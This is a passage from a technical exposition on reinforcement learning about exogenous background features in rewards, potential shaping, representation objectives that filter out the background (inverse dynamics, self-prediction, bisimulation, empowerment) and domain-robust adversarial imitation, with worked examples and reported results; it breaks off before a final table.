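Shopkeepers face both situations. Wan and colleagues model a vendor who orders stock while customers' demand varies at random. If orders arrive immediately, the cost of a day is

c · max(stock + order − demand, 0) + p · max(demand − stock − order, 0)

where c is the cost of holding an unsold item and p is the penalty for a lost sale. Demand is exogenous, but it affects the cost jointly with the order. An extra item saves p when demand is high and costs c when demand is low.

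On a single day with no initial stock, c = 1, p = 3, and demand equally likely to be 0 or 10, an order of q items, for q between 0 and 10, costs q if demand is 0 and 3(10 − q) if demand is 10. The average cost is 15 − q, so a vendor who must order before seeing the demand minimises it by ordering 10, for an average cost of 5. A vendor who sees the demand first can order that amount and incur no cost.

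In Wan and colleagues' main model, the vendor orders first and demand is independent from day to day, so averaging the cost over demand gives a function of stock and order alone that ranks all of the vendor's policies correctly. The designer has to average the cost rather than the demand. Replacing demand with its mean of 5 would make an order of 5 appear to cost nothing, when its average cost is 10.

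In Liang and colleagues' model, the agent sees the current exogenous state before it acts, and the reward depends on that state together with the stock and the order. The averaged cost is no longer enough, because a vendor who minimised it would order 10 items even when they knew no customers were coming.

In Liang and colleagues' work, keeping demand in the reward function also lets the vendor evaluate ordering policies it has never tried. Orders do not influence demand, so the vendor can use a past record of demand to compute what any policy would have cost each day. This makes deliberate experimentation unnecessary, but it requires a known reward function with demand as an input. They prove that learning without experimentation can fail when the reward function is unknown.

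Exogenous variation was a nuisance in the phone network, but a record of it can help an algorithm learn. Wan and colleagues measure how much it helps to observe demand, even after the order has been placed. They use regret, the total reward lost while learning. Over K episodes of H steps, the regret of the best algorithms grows as H·r·√K when the exogenous state is hidden and as H·√(rK) when the learner sees it, up to logarithmic factors. Here r is the number of independent ways in which the exogenous distribution can affect transitions and rewards. With r = 100, observing the exogenous state reduces regret about tenfold.

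Calling an input exogenous also doesn't restrict how the reward may depend on it. Wan and colleagues prove that any decision process with finitely many states, actions and reward values is equivalent to one in which all the randomness is exogenous. At each step, their construction draws a list that gives a next state and a reward for every combination of state and action. The agent's action then determines which entry for the current state takes effect. With two states, two actions and two possible rewards, there are up to 256 possible lists. The agent has no influence over which list is drawn, but computing the reward from the list requires knowing the action.

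Sometimes the joint effect occurs through the transitions instead, and an invariant reward can reflect it, as it did when crossing on red damaged the car. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) gives the example of a small investor. The share price is exogenous, and buying shares reduces the investor's cash by the number bought times the price. One investor buys a share at 20 and sells it at 30, while another buys at 30 and sells at 20. A reward that values every trade at the average price of 25 gives both investors zero. A reward equal to the change in cash does not depend directly on the price, but it gives the first investor 10 and the second −10.

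### When actions change the background

An investor who trades in large volumes moves the price, so the price is no longer exogenous. Maran and colleagues cite earlier work on trading that handles this, under mild assumptions, by charging for the price impact in the reward and leaving the price process unchanged. Without this adjustment, even a term that depends only on the background can affect how behaviours are ranked.

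In the example of the driver who soaks people at a bus stop, let b be whether the people are wet, and suppose the reward includes a term f(b) of −1 for every step on which they are wet. A driver hits the puddle at step 0, and the people are wet only at steps 1 and 2. With γ = 0.9, this term contributes −0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71 to that driver's return and nothing to the return of a driver who slows down. If their returns are otherwise equal, subtracting f from the reward makes the two drivers tie.

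The formula for f contains no action and no interaction, like the formula for the harmless weather term, but the transitions are different. In the proof above, we could take the expected future value F outside the maximum because the action had no effect on b′. Here the action changes the probability that the pedestrians get wet, so F has to stay inside.

A designer should therefore establish that a feature is exogenous before subtracting a term that depends on it, which can be difficult. Dietterich and colleagues search for combinations of state variables whose next value, given their current value, has almost no partial correlation with the action and the other variables. Partial correlation measures linear relationships, so it can miss nonlinear ones. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* identifies two further obstacles. An action's effect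 on a feature may be too small to detect with a reasonable amount of data, or it may be large but occur only in a state that the agent must plan deliberately to reach. For example, if all the training drives take place in dry weather, the pedestrians' clothes will seem unaffected by the driver.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is harmless even when it involves a background that the agent can change. For any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, the shaped reward is

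R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based reward shaping in 1999. Designers use it to give an agent hints before it reaches the goal, for instance by making the potential function Φ higher in states closer to the goal.

The proof that it preserves the ranking is a cancellation. Along any sequence of states, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

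Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so only the starting state's potential remains. All policies start from the same distribution of states, so this changes their average returns by the same amount.

A reward can therefore appear to care about the background and still be equivalent to an invariant one. Return to the bus stop, and let Φ be −1 when the pedestrians are wet and 0 when they are dry. With γ = 0.9, the shaping term fines the driver 0.9 for soaking them, pays 0.1 for each step on which they stay wet, and pays 1 when they dry off. The driver who hits the puddle at step 0 collects

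−0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 0

The later payments cancel the fine exactly, so this reward gives the same returns as no reward, and the fine does not deter the driver. If the designer keeps the fine but deletes the payments, the term is no longer potential shaping and the driver has a reason to slow down.

The cancellation also depends on how the task ends. If the episode stops at step 2, while the pedestrians are still wet, the driver has received −0.9 + 0.09 = −0.81 and never gets the final reward that would cancel it. In tasks that end, designers therefore set the potential to zero at the end so that the terms still cancel.

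Subtracting an exogenous term turns out to be a form of potential shaping. When the process has no final step, the expected discounted sum of f satisfies F(b) = f(b) + γE[F(b′) | b], which rearranges to

−f(b) = γE[F(b′) | b] − F(b)

The right-hand side is a shaping term with potential F, averaged over the next background. So subtracting f has the same effect on returns as adding that shaping term. If actions affect b, the expected value of F(b′) also depends on the action, and in general no single potential makes the equation hold.

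Shaping also complicates the use of the four-part decomposition. The fine at the bus stop applies only if the pedestrians are dry and the driver hits the puddle, so it is an interaction between background and action, yet it has no effect on the ranking. When the agent can change the background, finding an interaction in a reward does not prove that an invariant reward would lose anything. (The same freedom limits what anyone can infer about a reward from behaviour.)

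However, shaping cannot remove the reward's dependence on colour in the traffic-light example. The colour is the only part of the situation that changes, and the driver has no influence on the next colour. On average, any shaping term therefore depends only on the current colour and adds the same amount to going as to waiting. On green, going still earns 1 more than waiting, and on red it still earns 1 less. No choice of potential makes these two differences equal, as an invariant reward would require.

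## Do learned features that filter out the background keep what the reward needs?

In the traffic-light and umbrella examples, someone had already divided the state into x and b. A robot with a camera receives only pixels, so its designers usually train a representation φ to filter out the background, then compute the reward, the policy or both from φ. If φ gives two states the same numbers, nothing computed from it can treat them differently. The training signal therefore determines which distinctions φ keeps, often before anyone has written the reward.

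Four training signals are common. Inverse dynamics trains φ to predict the agent's action from the states before and after it. Latent self-prediction trains φ to predict its own next value. Bisimulation merges states that have equal rewards and equal futures. Empowerment keeps information that identifies which skill the agent was using. None of the four needs labels for the background, unlike adversarial methods, which remove information that identifies an observation's domain.

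### How much a representation has to keep

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines two standards. A representation is π\*-sufficient for a set of rewards if, for every reward in the set, the optimal policy acts the same way in any two states that φ merges. It is Q\*-sufficient if merged states also have the same Q\*(s, a), the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. Q\*-sufficiency is stricter, and it guarantees that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates these values, converges to the optimal policy. A representation that is only π\*-sufficient can express the optimal policy, but Q-learning may never find it.

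Both standards depend on which rewards are in the set. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, give the example of a 3 × 3 grid in which the agent earns 1 for reaching the right-hand column. Moving right is optimal everywhere, so a representation that merges all nine squares is enough to express the best policy. If the goal moves to the middle column, that representation can no longer express the best policy, because the agent has to know which side of the goal it is on. A representation that records the column works for both goals.

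### Predicting the agent's actions

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, developed a widely studied form of inverse dynamics called AC-State. The agent first collects data, for instance by acting at random. The algorithm then picks a time t and a number of steps k, encodes the states at times t and t + k, and predicts the action taken at time t. Training minimises

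−log P(aₜ | φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊ₖ), k)

Among the encoders that achieve the lowest loss, the algorithm searches for the one with the fewest distinct outputs. Without this preference, an encoder that copied the whole state, and so filtered out nothing, would do just as well.

This should find the right features for two reasons. Exogenous features, such as cars on the far side of a divided motorway, carry no information about what the agent did, so the encoder can reach the lowest loss without them. And if one action leads to state u and another to state v, the predictor has to distinguish u from v to identify the action, so the encoder cannot merge them. The proof assumes that the controllable part of the state changes deterministically and that the agent can get from any controllable state to any other within D steps. It also assumes that the policy that collected the data ignored the exogenous part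 and tried every action everywhere.

A model that looks only one step ahead may merge two states if no state leads to both in one step. On a robot arm with nine positions, Lamb and colleagues found that a one-step model merged three distant positions, while AC-State, which looks several steps ahead, recovered all nine.

In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found a gap in the guarantee. The proof requires u and v to have a common starting point, meaning an earlier state from which the agent can reach either one in the same number of steps. Lamb and colleagues assumed that D steps would always be enough. In a four-state counterexample, the agent can get from any state to any other within three steps (D = 3), but two of the states have no common starting point fewer than four steps back. AC-State with a three-step limit merges these two states, even though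 the agent can control which one it reaches. Levine and colleagues prove that 2D² + D steps (21 when D is 3) are enough whenever a common starting point exists.

Some pairs of states cannot be reached from any common starting point in the same number of steps. For example, a knight on a chessboard changes square colour with every move, so it can never reach a black square and a white square from the same start in the same number of moves. Levine and colleagues address this by training the encoder to predict its own next output as well as the action. In an image-based maze with similarly periodic movement, this gave a usable representation in 19 of 20 training runs, compared with 1 of 20 for AC-State. They describe AC-State's failures of this kind as edge cases, because a single state in which the agent can stay put is enough to avoid them.

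An earlier method, from *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, uses a classifier to predict which whole sequence of actions led to an observation. If the classifier gives two sequences nearly equal probabilities across the observations, the algorithm treats them as leading to the same state and discards one.

Even with these guarantees, the learned features can drop the colour of a traffic light on a timer, because the colour does not help to work out whether the driver pressed the accelerator. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, saying that their representation is enough for optimal behaviour if the reward does not depend on the exogenous part.

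### States that need different actions

Rakelly and colleagues prove that inverse dynamics is not sufficient for all rewards (their Proposition 3). In their counterexample, the representation merges two states even though the better action in one is the worse in the other.

A driving example with the same structure shows why this can happen. Suppose a driver is equally likely to start at a north or a south junction. At the north junction, a left turn leads home and a right turn leads to a dead end. At the south junction, a right turn leads to the driver's office and a left turn leads to a different dead end. Reaching home or the office earns a reward of 1. Each of the four destinations follows from only one turn, so an encoder can merge the two junctions and still predict every action perfectly from the destination. But a driver who cannot tell the junctions apart reaches home or the office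 only half the time, so the expected return is 0.5 instead of 1. Rakelly and colleagues report the same two returns for their counterexample.

Proposition 3 also rules out fixing this by training the representation to predict the reward too. Both junctions have an immediate reward of zero, and the difference between them appears only one step later, so a representation that merges them predicts the reward at each perfectly.

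The merger depends on the driver having no control over which junction came up. If an earlier turn had determined whether the driver reached the north or south junction, a multi-step model would have to distinguish the two to predict that turn.

Rakelly and colleagues also tested inverse dynamics on a simple video game in which the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained representations on 50,000 transitions from random play, froze them, and then trained agents that saw only the representation. The fruit's movements, unlike the paddle's, do not reveal the player's action. With inverse dynamics, the agents learned more slowly and ended with lower returns, and the researchers could not accurately recover the fruit's position from the representation. Adding coloured circles to the background widened the gap. They point out that a self-driving car trained this way might run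 a red light, because its representation could likewise leave out the traffic light.

### Predicting the next representation

In latent self-prediction, one network encodes the current state and another predicts the encoding of the next state. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) work this way. They don't predict every pixel, so they can leave out detail that is hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves.

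Prediction error can't be the only training objective, because an encoder can minimise it by giving every state the same code. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) demonstrates this with images of a single dot. The system normally also predicts actions, and when the researchers switched off action prediction, the encoder gave every image essentially the same code. Other systems prevent this by forcing the codes to vary.

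Rakelly and colleagues study an idealised version that cannot collapse in this way. It maximises the mutual information

I(φ(sₜ₊₁) ; φ(sₜ), aₜ)

which measures how much the current code and action reduce uncertainty about the next code. They prove that any representation that achieves the maximum is sufficient for every reward function (Proposition 1).

Training has to include the action, or the representation can lose information the reward needs. In a variant of the fruit game, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit, and a single action opens or closes it. Under random play, the gripper's current position helps predict its next position only if the model is given the action. Representations trained without the action captured the gripper's position no better than chance, so the agent could do little more than move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

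For Proposition 1, Rakelly and colleagues also assume that the reward depends only on the state. Under that assumption, a feature that changes at random and affects nothing else can make a state more or less rewarding, but it cannot change which action is best. A reward for going on green and waiting on red breaks the assumption because it depends on the light and the action together. If the colour is random at every step and crossing on red does not affect later states, recording the colour does not improve predictions, and the proposition does not apply. If the next state recorded whether the driver had just run a red light, predicting that record would require the colour, and the proposition would cover the example.

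### A relevant feature that nobody can predict

Pendharkar built a small environment to test this case. Each observation is a 12 × 12 greyscale image with a background that moves in a fixed pattern. A 3 × 3 patch in one corner shows a single bit, either 0 or 1. In the most relevant version, the agent cannot influence the bit, and it earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 otherwise. The best action therefore depends only on the bit, which is easy to see.

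One setting, the probability that the bit keeps its value at the next step, controls how predictable the bit is without changing its effect on the reward. At 0.5 the bit is a fresh coin toss at every step, and at 1 it never changes. Pendharkar also varied whether the agent could control the bit and whether the bit affected the reward, which gives four kinds of feature.

Six training objectives used identical encoders: pixel reconstruction, plain self-prediction, self-prediction given the action, self-prediction with an added component that infers actions, inverse dynamics, and self-prediction with reward labels. A linear classifier, or probe, was then trained to predict the bit from each frozen representation. The table gives the probe's mean accuracy over three training runs for an unpredictable bit, where 0.5 is chance.

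| Training objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Self-prediction given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Self-prediction with action inference | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, actions usually match the bit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
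| Self-prediction with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

In the main comparison, where the agent acted at random, plain self-prediction scored 0.51 on the exogenous relevant bit and inverse dynamics scored 0.52. Adding reward labels raised self-prediction to 1.00. Reconstruction also scored 1.00, but only because it kept everything, including the irrelevant bits a filter should remove.

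Capacity does not explain the loss. When Pendharkar enlarged the representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers, plain self-prediction improved only from 0.51 to 0.56. The representations had not collapsed either, because they still varied in many independent directions. The loss did depend on how predictable the bit was. In a second environment, plain self-prediction scored 1.00 when the bit never changed and averaged 0.61 when it was a coin toss.

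Retaining the bit took few reward labels. With labels on 400 of the 20,000 training transitions (2%), the average accuracy was 0.77, just above the 0.75 threshold that Pendharkar chose for counting the bit as retained. With labels on 5%, it was 1.00.

The two simplest forms of self-prediction also lost the controllable bits, which complicates the explanation. For plain self-prediction this resembles the gripper, since random actions make a controllable bit unpredictable. But the version that receives the action could in principle predict a bit that the action toggles, and it still scored 0.51. Its failure on the exogenous bit is therefore weak evidence that unpredictability was the cause. The encoder may have satisfied its objective by representing the predictable background, without keeping either bit.

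Pendharkar also tested only tiny, synthetic environments, with three runs per setting and no large pretrained models. The experiments show that the failure can occur, but not how common it is.

The effect of reward labels in Pendharkar's environment is consistent with Proposition 3, under which reward prediction does not repair inverse dynamics. In that environment the bit affects the immediate reward, so predicting the reward requires knowing the bit. At the two junctions, the immediate rewards are equal and only later rewards differ. Predicting immediate rewards therefore preserves a light that determines this step's reward, but it may not preserve a feature whose effect on the reward is delayed.

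Inverse dynamics kept the exogenous relevant bit when the actions in the training data usually matched it, because the bit then helped to predict the action. Bastankhah and colleagues show that this effect can also preserve noise. They trained AC-State on data from a maze in which the agent partly followed a random noise variable. The more the agent's movements depended on the noise, the more the representation recorded it. So data from people who respond to a background feature can make inverse dynamics retain that feature, whether or not the reward depends on it.

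Even with that, an encoder trained on data from law-abiding drivers may not record a traffic light's colour. In Pendharkar's main environment, the action has no effect on the next image when the bit is exogenous, so the bit is the only clue to the action. But a car's movement already shows whether the driver went or waited, so the encoder might not need the light's colour to identify the action.

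### Merging states with equal rewards and equal futures

Bisimulation uses the reward from the start, and it takes account of delayed effects. It divides the states into groups so that any two states in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action:

- They give the same immediate reward.
- They have the same probability of leading to each group at the next step.

The two junctions fail the second condition. A left turn from the north junction leads to a rewarded state and a left turn from the south junction does not, so bisimulation keeps the junctions separate. It also keeps the wind in the sailor example, because the same course leads to different places in different winds. It can discard the plane overhead, which affects neither the reward nor the future of anything the reward depends on. Bastankhah and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward does not depend on the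 control-irrelevant part of the state, neither does the coarsest grouping that satisfies both conditions.

Whether bisimulation separates red traffic lights from green ones depends on which reward it uses. Under the true reward, going earns 1 on green and 0 on red, so the two colours belong in different groups. Under the designer's invariant reward, the colour affects neither the reward nor the next colour, so bisimulation merges red and green. The resulting representation is sufficient for the invariant reward, but a designer who later wanted to penalise running red lights would have to retrain it.

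Bastankhah and colleagues observed a milder version of the same problem in a two-dimensional maze. When the reward depended on the distance to a goal point, a bisimulation representation recorded both coordinates of the agent's position. When the reward depended only on the horizontal coordinate, the representation became much less sensitive to the vertical one. An agent that later had to reach a particular vertical coordinate would have little information about its own.

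These guarantees also concern exact bisimulation, which learned systems only approximate. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method trains the distance between two codes to equal the difference in their rewards plus a discounted distance between their predicted next codes. Bastankhah and colleagues tested it with five irrelevant noise variables. The representation largely ignored noise that was independent from step to step, but much more noise entered it when the noise was correlated over time. The learned model could then predict future noise from current noise, so states that differed only in noise appeared to have different futures.

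Pendharkar used bisimulation as a yardstick instead of a training method. Exact bisimulation puts a distance of 1 between the two values of the exogenous relevant bit. In a representation trained by plain self-prediction, the average codes for the two values were only 0.105 apart, against about 1.998 for pixel reconstruction. (These two numbers are on a different scale from the theoretical distance, and they come from a single run.)

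### Keeping what reveals the skill

Empowerment needs neither a reward nor a prepared dataset. The agent picks a skill z at random from its repertoire and follows it from a starting state s₀ to a state s⁺. A second network predicts the skill from these two states, and training favours repertoires that make its predictions informative.

Bastankhah and colleagues take two representations from the guessing network. The forward representation φ(s₀) groups states by what the agent can do next. The backward representation ψ(s⁺) groups them by how the agent could have reached them. If a door is randomly locked or open when the agent arrives, the two outcomes have the same backward representation because the same skills lead to both. Their forward representations differ because an open door gives the agent more options.

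Their results use the earlier split of the state into y, which the agent controls, and the uncontrollable parts w, which affects y, and e, which does not. Theorem 5.4 is the result, mentioned earlier, that at least one optimal repertoire ignores e. The proof idea is easiest to follow when the agent runs each skill for a fixed number of steps. Write u for the pair (y, w), and a superscript + for values at the end. For any given starting state, the information that the final state provides about the skill is

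I(Z ; u⁺, e⁺) = I(Z ; e⁺) + I(Z ; u⁺ | e⁺)

The agent cannot influence e, so e⁺ alone gives no information about the skill and the term I(Z ; e⁺) is zero. The remaining term is the information u⁺ gives about the skill, averaged over the possible final values of e. For at least one of these values, e\*, this information is at least as great as the average. We can now replace each skill with a variant of the background-blind imitator that, at each step, takes each action with the original skill's probability conditional on the current u and on e ending at e\*. Since e has no effect on u, the replacement skills lead to the same distribution of u⁺ as the originals did in the cases that ended at e\*. The replacements' outcomes therefore give at least as much information about the skill as the originals' did on average.

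Bastankhah and colleagues make two minimality assumptions to exclude optimal repertoires that respond to e. The first is that, among policies with the same occupancy measure, the agent uses one whose actions carry the least information about the state. The second is that the representations merge two states exactly when both lead to the same guesses about the skill. Under these assumptions, they conclude that both representations ignore e if e can eventually reach any of its values from any other.

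This conclusion depends on the number of steps being fixed. The paper's main definition of empowerment draws that number at random, and then an otherwise irrelevant clock on the wall can help identify the skill. Suppose one skill visits rooms A and B in the order A, B, A, B, and another in the order B, A, B, A. Someone who finds the agent in room A cannot be sure which skill it was using, but can tell by checking the clock. The clock is part of e, yet the best guess about the skill depends on it, so a minimal representation would record it. The paper's proof does not account for this because it treats u⁺ and e⁺ as independent, although both depend on how much time has passed.

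### What empowerment can still lose

Ignoring e is only useful if the representation keeps y and w, and Proposition 5.7 shows that it may not. For example, suppose the agent can reach two states, H and K, in exactly the same ways. From either state, one action always leads to J and another always leads to L. A third action leads to J with probability 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K. An optimal repertoire never uses the third action, because its random outcome makes the skill harder to guess. The remaining actions work identically in H and K, so both representations merge the two states.

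For some rewards this merger is harmless. If the reward depends only on whether the agent arrives at J or L, one of the two certain actions is always at least as good as the random one. But suppose J is worth 1, L is worth 0, and the certain action that leads to J carries a penalty of 0.6. That action earns 0.4 from either state. The random action has no penalty and earns an average of 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K. The best choice is therefore the certain action from H and the random action from K, so an agent that cannot distinguish H from K will choose the worse action in one of them.

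Proposition 5.8 gives conditions that rule out such losses. The control-relevant part u must change deterministically, the agent must run each skill for a fixed number of steps n, and for any two values of u there must be a starting point from which the agent can reach both in n steps. The proof shows that an optimal repertoire includes a skill for reaching each reachable outcome. Because nothing is random, each skill leads to only one outcome from a given starting point. The two outcomes therefore correspond to different skills, and the backward representation has to distinguish them. The third condition resembles the common starting point that Levine and colleagues require for AC-State.

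The conditions restrict w more than the proposition suggests. If the wind changes deterministically and the sailor cannot influence it, no starting point can lead to two different winds after n steps. The connectivity condition therefore fails whenever the wind can vary at all. In effect, the guarantee covers only controllable features, so it does not apply to a sailor who has to read the wind.

The researchers computed the optimal repertoires exactly in 50 randomly generated five-state environments that met the conditions. No two states in an environment had the same backward representation. The researchers also added time-correlated noise variables to a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen, and tested METRA, a practical empowerment algorithm, on each. Varying a real state variable changed the learned representation at least about 1,000 times as much as varying a noise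 variable. Agents trained to maximise reward did better with these representations than with the raw, noisy states.

In the maze, the representation also excluded noise patterns that were absent from training, and a linear model could recover the agent's coordinates from the representation almost perfectly. METRA has no explicit term that limits information, yet the representation still excluded the noise when the networks were larger. The minimality assumptions may therefore be easier to satisfy in practice than they appear in theory.

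### Why the guarantee and the failure are compatible

Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that, under the conditions of Proposition 5.8, the backward representation is sufficient for optimising any reward that depends only on the control-relevant part of the state. Pendharkar found that reward-free objectives lose a "control-relevant" feature. These findings are compatible because the two papers use "control-relevant" differently.

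In the three-way split, Pendharkar's bit belongs to e because the agent cannot change it and it does not affect anything the agent can change. But the reward depends on it, so the guarantee does not apply. Pendharkar did not test empowerment, but the theory predicts that a minimal empowerment representation would also discard the bit. The noise experiments are not evidence against this prediction, because the added noise never affected the reward.

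If crossing on red can damage the car, the colour of the light affects how a controllable feature changes, so the light then belongs to w. A representation must include the colour to capture what the driver can bring about. Proposition 5.8 still does not guarantee that an empowerment representation will keep the colour, because the driver cannot control the light and its colour varies.

A description of the task, like reward labels, can identify uncontrollable features that a filter should keep. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, gave a vision-language model the name of each task and three images, and asked it to suggest which objects belonged in the foreground. A segmentation model located those objects, and the researchers trained a network to replace everything else with a plain background. On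 eight simulated control tasks, an agent trained on the masked images had an average return of 769, compared with 767 for one trained on full scenes. Removing the background did not lower the return because the masks kept the agent's body and the objects it needed. This procedure would be safe for driving only if the list of foreground objects included the traffic light.

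## What does invariance cost when the background is correlated with the behaviour?

Suppose a person demonstrates a task in a kitchen and a robot practises it in a laboratory, so that all the videos of skilled behaviour show the kitchen and all the clumsy ones show the laboratory. A reward learned from these videos may just reward being in a kitchen. Making the reward ignore the room should prevent this, but a method that removes everything that differs between the two sets of videos also removes the difference between skilled and clumsy behaviour.

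### A classifier as the reward

In adversarial imitation, nobody writes a reward by hand. A classifier D, called the discriminator, takes a state or image s and outputs the probability that it came from the expert and not from the learner. It trains to maximise

E_expert[log D(s)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s))]

The learner trains by reinforcement learning on a reward that rises with D, such as −log(1 − D(s)), and its training alternates with the discriminator's. Ideally, the learner matches the expert so closely that the discriminator can do no better than D = 0.5. Ho and Ermon introduced this method in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It is still used to train robot policies, for example in *TAD* (2026), which also mentions that the discriminator's accuracy and the robot's success can diverge.

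If the learner's scenery differs from the expert's, a perfectly accurate discriminator can give a reward that does not separate any two policies. Let pE(s) and pL(s) be the frequencies of image s in the expert's and the learner's data. The best possible discriminator is D(s) = pE(s) / (pE(s) + pL(s)), so the reward is log(1 + pE(s)/pL(s)). If the learner's scenery never appears in the expert's videos, pE(s) is zero for every image the learner produces, and the reward is log 1 = 0 whatever the robot does. All policies get the same reward because the background alone determines it, unlike in the traffic light example, where drivers tied because the reward ignored the background.

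### Succeeding on scenery alone

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that this happens in practice. For each task, they recorded 100 demonstrations by people remotely controlling a simulated robot arm. For evaluation only, the robot scored 1 for each step on which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode. One task was to lift a red block, and a second version of it added two irrelevant blocks.

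The main comparison was GAIL with early stopping, which restarts an episode once the robot seems to be succeeding. This keeps success rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator can still use it to identify the expert. The method scored about 165 on the simple task but only about 30 with the extra blocks.

The discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. These positions identified the expert's videos perfectly, and the robot could not change them because the simulator placed the blocks before the robot moved. The discriminator classified 25 new demonstrations as the learner's. When the researchers started the learner's training episodes from block positions taken from the demonstrations, the positions no longer distinguished the learner from the expert, and the robot did much better.

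The problem tends to get worse as the learner improves. Early in training, both the robot's clumsy movements and the scenery distinguish it from the expert. Later its movements become less informative, so the discriminator relies more on the scenery. Generic ways to simplify the discriminator do not solve this, because it has to detect the position of the red block while ignoring the positions of the other two blocks.

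Żołna and colleagues' own method, TRAIL, adds a set of images in which only the background can distinguish expert from learner. By default these are the first 10 frames of each episode, when neither has made much progress on the task. If the discriminator classifies at least 50% of these frames correctly, training pushes it to do worse on them. TRAIL scored about 155 on the simple task and about 180 with the extra blocks. In a harder test that also changed the robot's appearance, frames of random movement worked about as well as early frames. But the constraint was not enough by itself. Without random distortions of the training images, TRAIL scored only about 10 with the extra blocks.

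The researchers also trained robots with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame, as if a discriminator had used the scenery to tell them apart perfectly. With the extra blocks, the robot learned almost nothing. On the simple task, it reached about half of TRAIL's score even though all its own frames earned zero, probably because the learning algorithm also trained on the recorded expert frames and could still learn to assign higher value to similar states.

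### Features that hide the domain

In Żołna and colleagues' main tasks, the expert and the learner used the same robot in the same workspace. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, studied experts and learners in different domains, meaning settings with different colours, camera angles or bodies. In their simulated tasks, the agent moved a point to a target, reached for a target with a two-jointed arm, or balanced a pole.

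The discriminator begins with a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers. One classifier takes the features of two images, four steps apart, and predicts whether the images show the expert. Its output is the reward. A second classifier predicts the domain from the features. The feature extractor is trained to help the first classifier and hinder the second, by reversing the sign of the training signal from the second. This method, called domain confusion, aims to remove all information about the domain from the features. A weight λ sets its strength.

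Stadie and colleagues found that domain confusion was essential for good performance on all three tasks. But when its weight λ was too high, training destroyed information too quickly to recover an accurate reward. The pole task had no target point to serve as a landmark, and changing the camera angle left its features with too little information, so the researchers changed only the pole's colour.

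Domain confusion also needs data in which the background does not perfectly predict whether a video shows the expert. Suppose all 100 expert videos were filmed in the kitchen and all 100 learner videos in the laboratory. Features that do not distinguish the rooms then cannot distinguish the expert from the learner either. Tuning λ does not help, because any setting that fully removes information about the room also removes the reward signal.

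Stadie and colleagues therefore also collect videos of a non-expert in the expert's domain. If a novice fumbles in the same kitchen as the expert, the discriminator cannot use the room to tell them apart. Okumura, Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Domain-Adversarial and -Conditional State Space Model for Imitation Learning*, explain that this also discourages the domain classifier from using skill as a clue to the domain, because the expert and novice videos have the same domain label but differ in skill. In one of their tasks, plugging in a connector, human fingers held the connector in the expert's videos and robot fingers held it in the learner's.

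Novice videos weaken the correlation but may not remove it. Suppose we add 100 novice videos from the kitchen and another 100 learner videos from the laboratory. Half of the kitchen videos now show the expert, but none of the laboratory videos do.

### Limiting domain information instead of removing it

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, argue that removing all domain information is the wrong goal. In their toy example, each image consists of two bits, one for the domain and one for whether the agent is at the target. The expert is at the target in 4 of its 6 images, and the learner is there in 1 of its 6.

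The reward should depend on the target bit. But an image with the agent at the target has a 4/5 probability of coming from the expert's domain, compared with 2/7 for any other image, so the target bit carries information about the domain. An encoder that ignores the domain bit must therefore also discard the target bit to meet the requirement of zero domain information.

The example shows that "invariance" has two meanings. Under the earlier definition, a feature is invariant if changing only the background leaves it unchanged: φ(x, b) = φ(x, b′). The target bit passes this test. Domain confusion aims for statistical independence, which means the feature must not predict the domain in the training data. If good behaviour is more common in one domain, a feature that measures only good behaviour fails this second test.

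Cetin and Celiktutan's method, DisentanGAIL, sets separate limits for two kinds of data:

- **Expert and learner videos.** The features may carry less than 1 bit of information about the domain (0.99 in practice). A full bit would identify the domain of every image, and the discriminator could then rely on the domain alone.
- **Videos in which nobody attempts the task.** The limit is almost zero (0.001 bits). If random behaviour makes similar progress towards the goal in both domains, any remaining difference is background. TRAIL's early frames rely on the same reasoning.

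The 0.99-bit limit is loose, because features that identify the domain correctly 99.9% of the time carry about 0.99 bits. Even so, it seems to help. In a reaching task where only the appearance of the scene differed, scores were scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert's performance. The average score was 0.20 with no limits, 0.59 with only the 0.99-bit limit, and 0.89 with both limits. The 0.99-bit limit may help because the penalty weakens only after the estimated information falls below half the limit, so the features may contain much less than 0.99 bits.

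The table shows the results of tightening the limit on expert and learner videos, where both the scene's appearance and the agent's body differed between domains.

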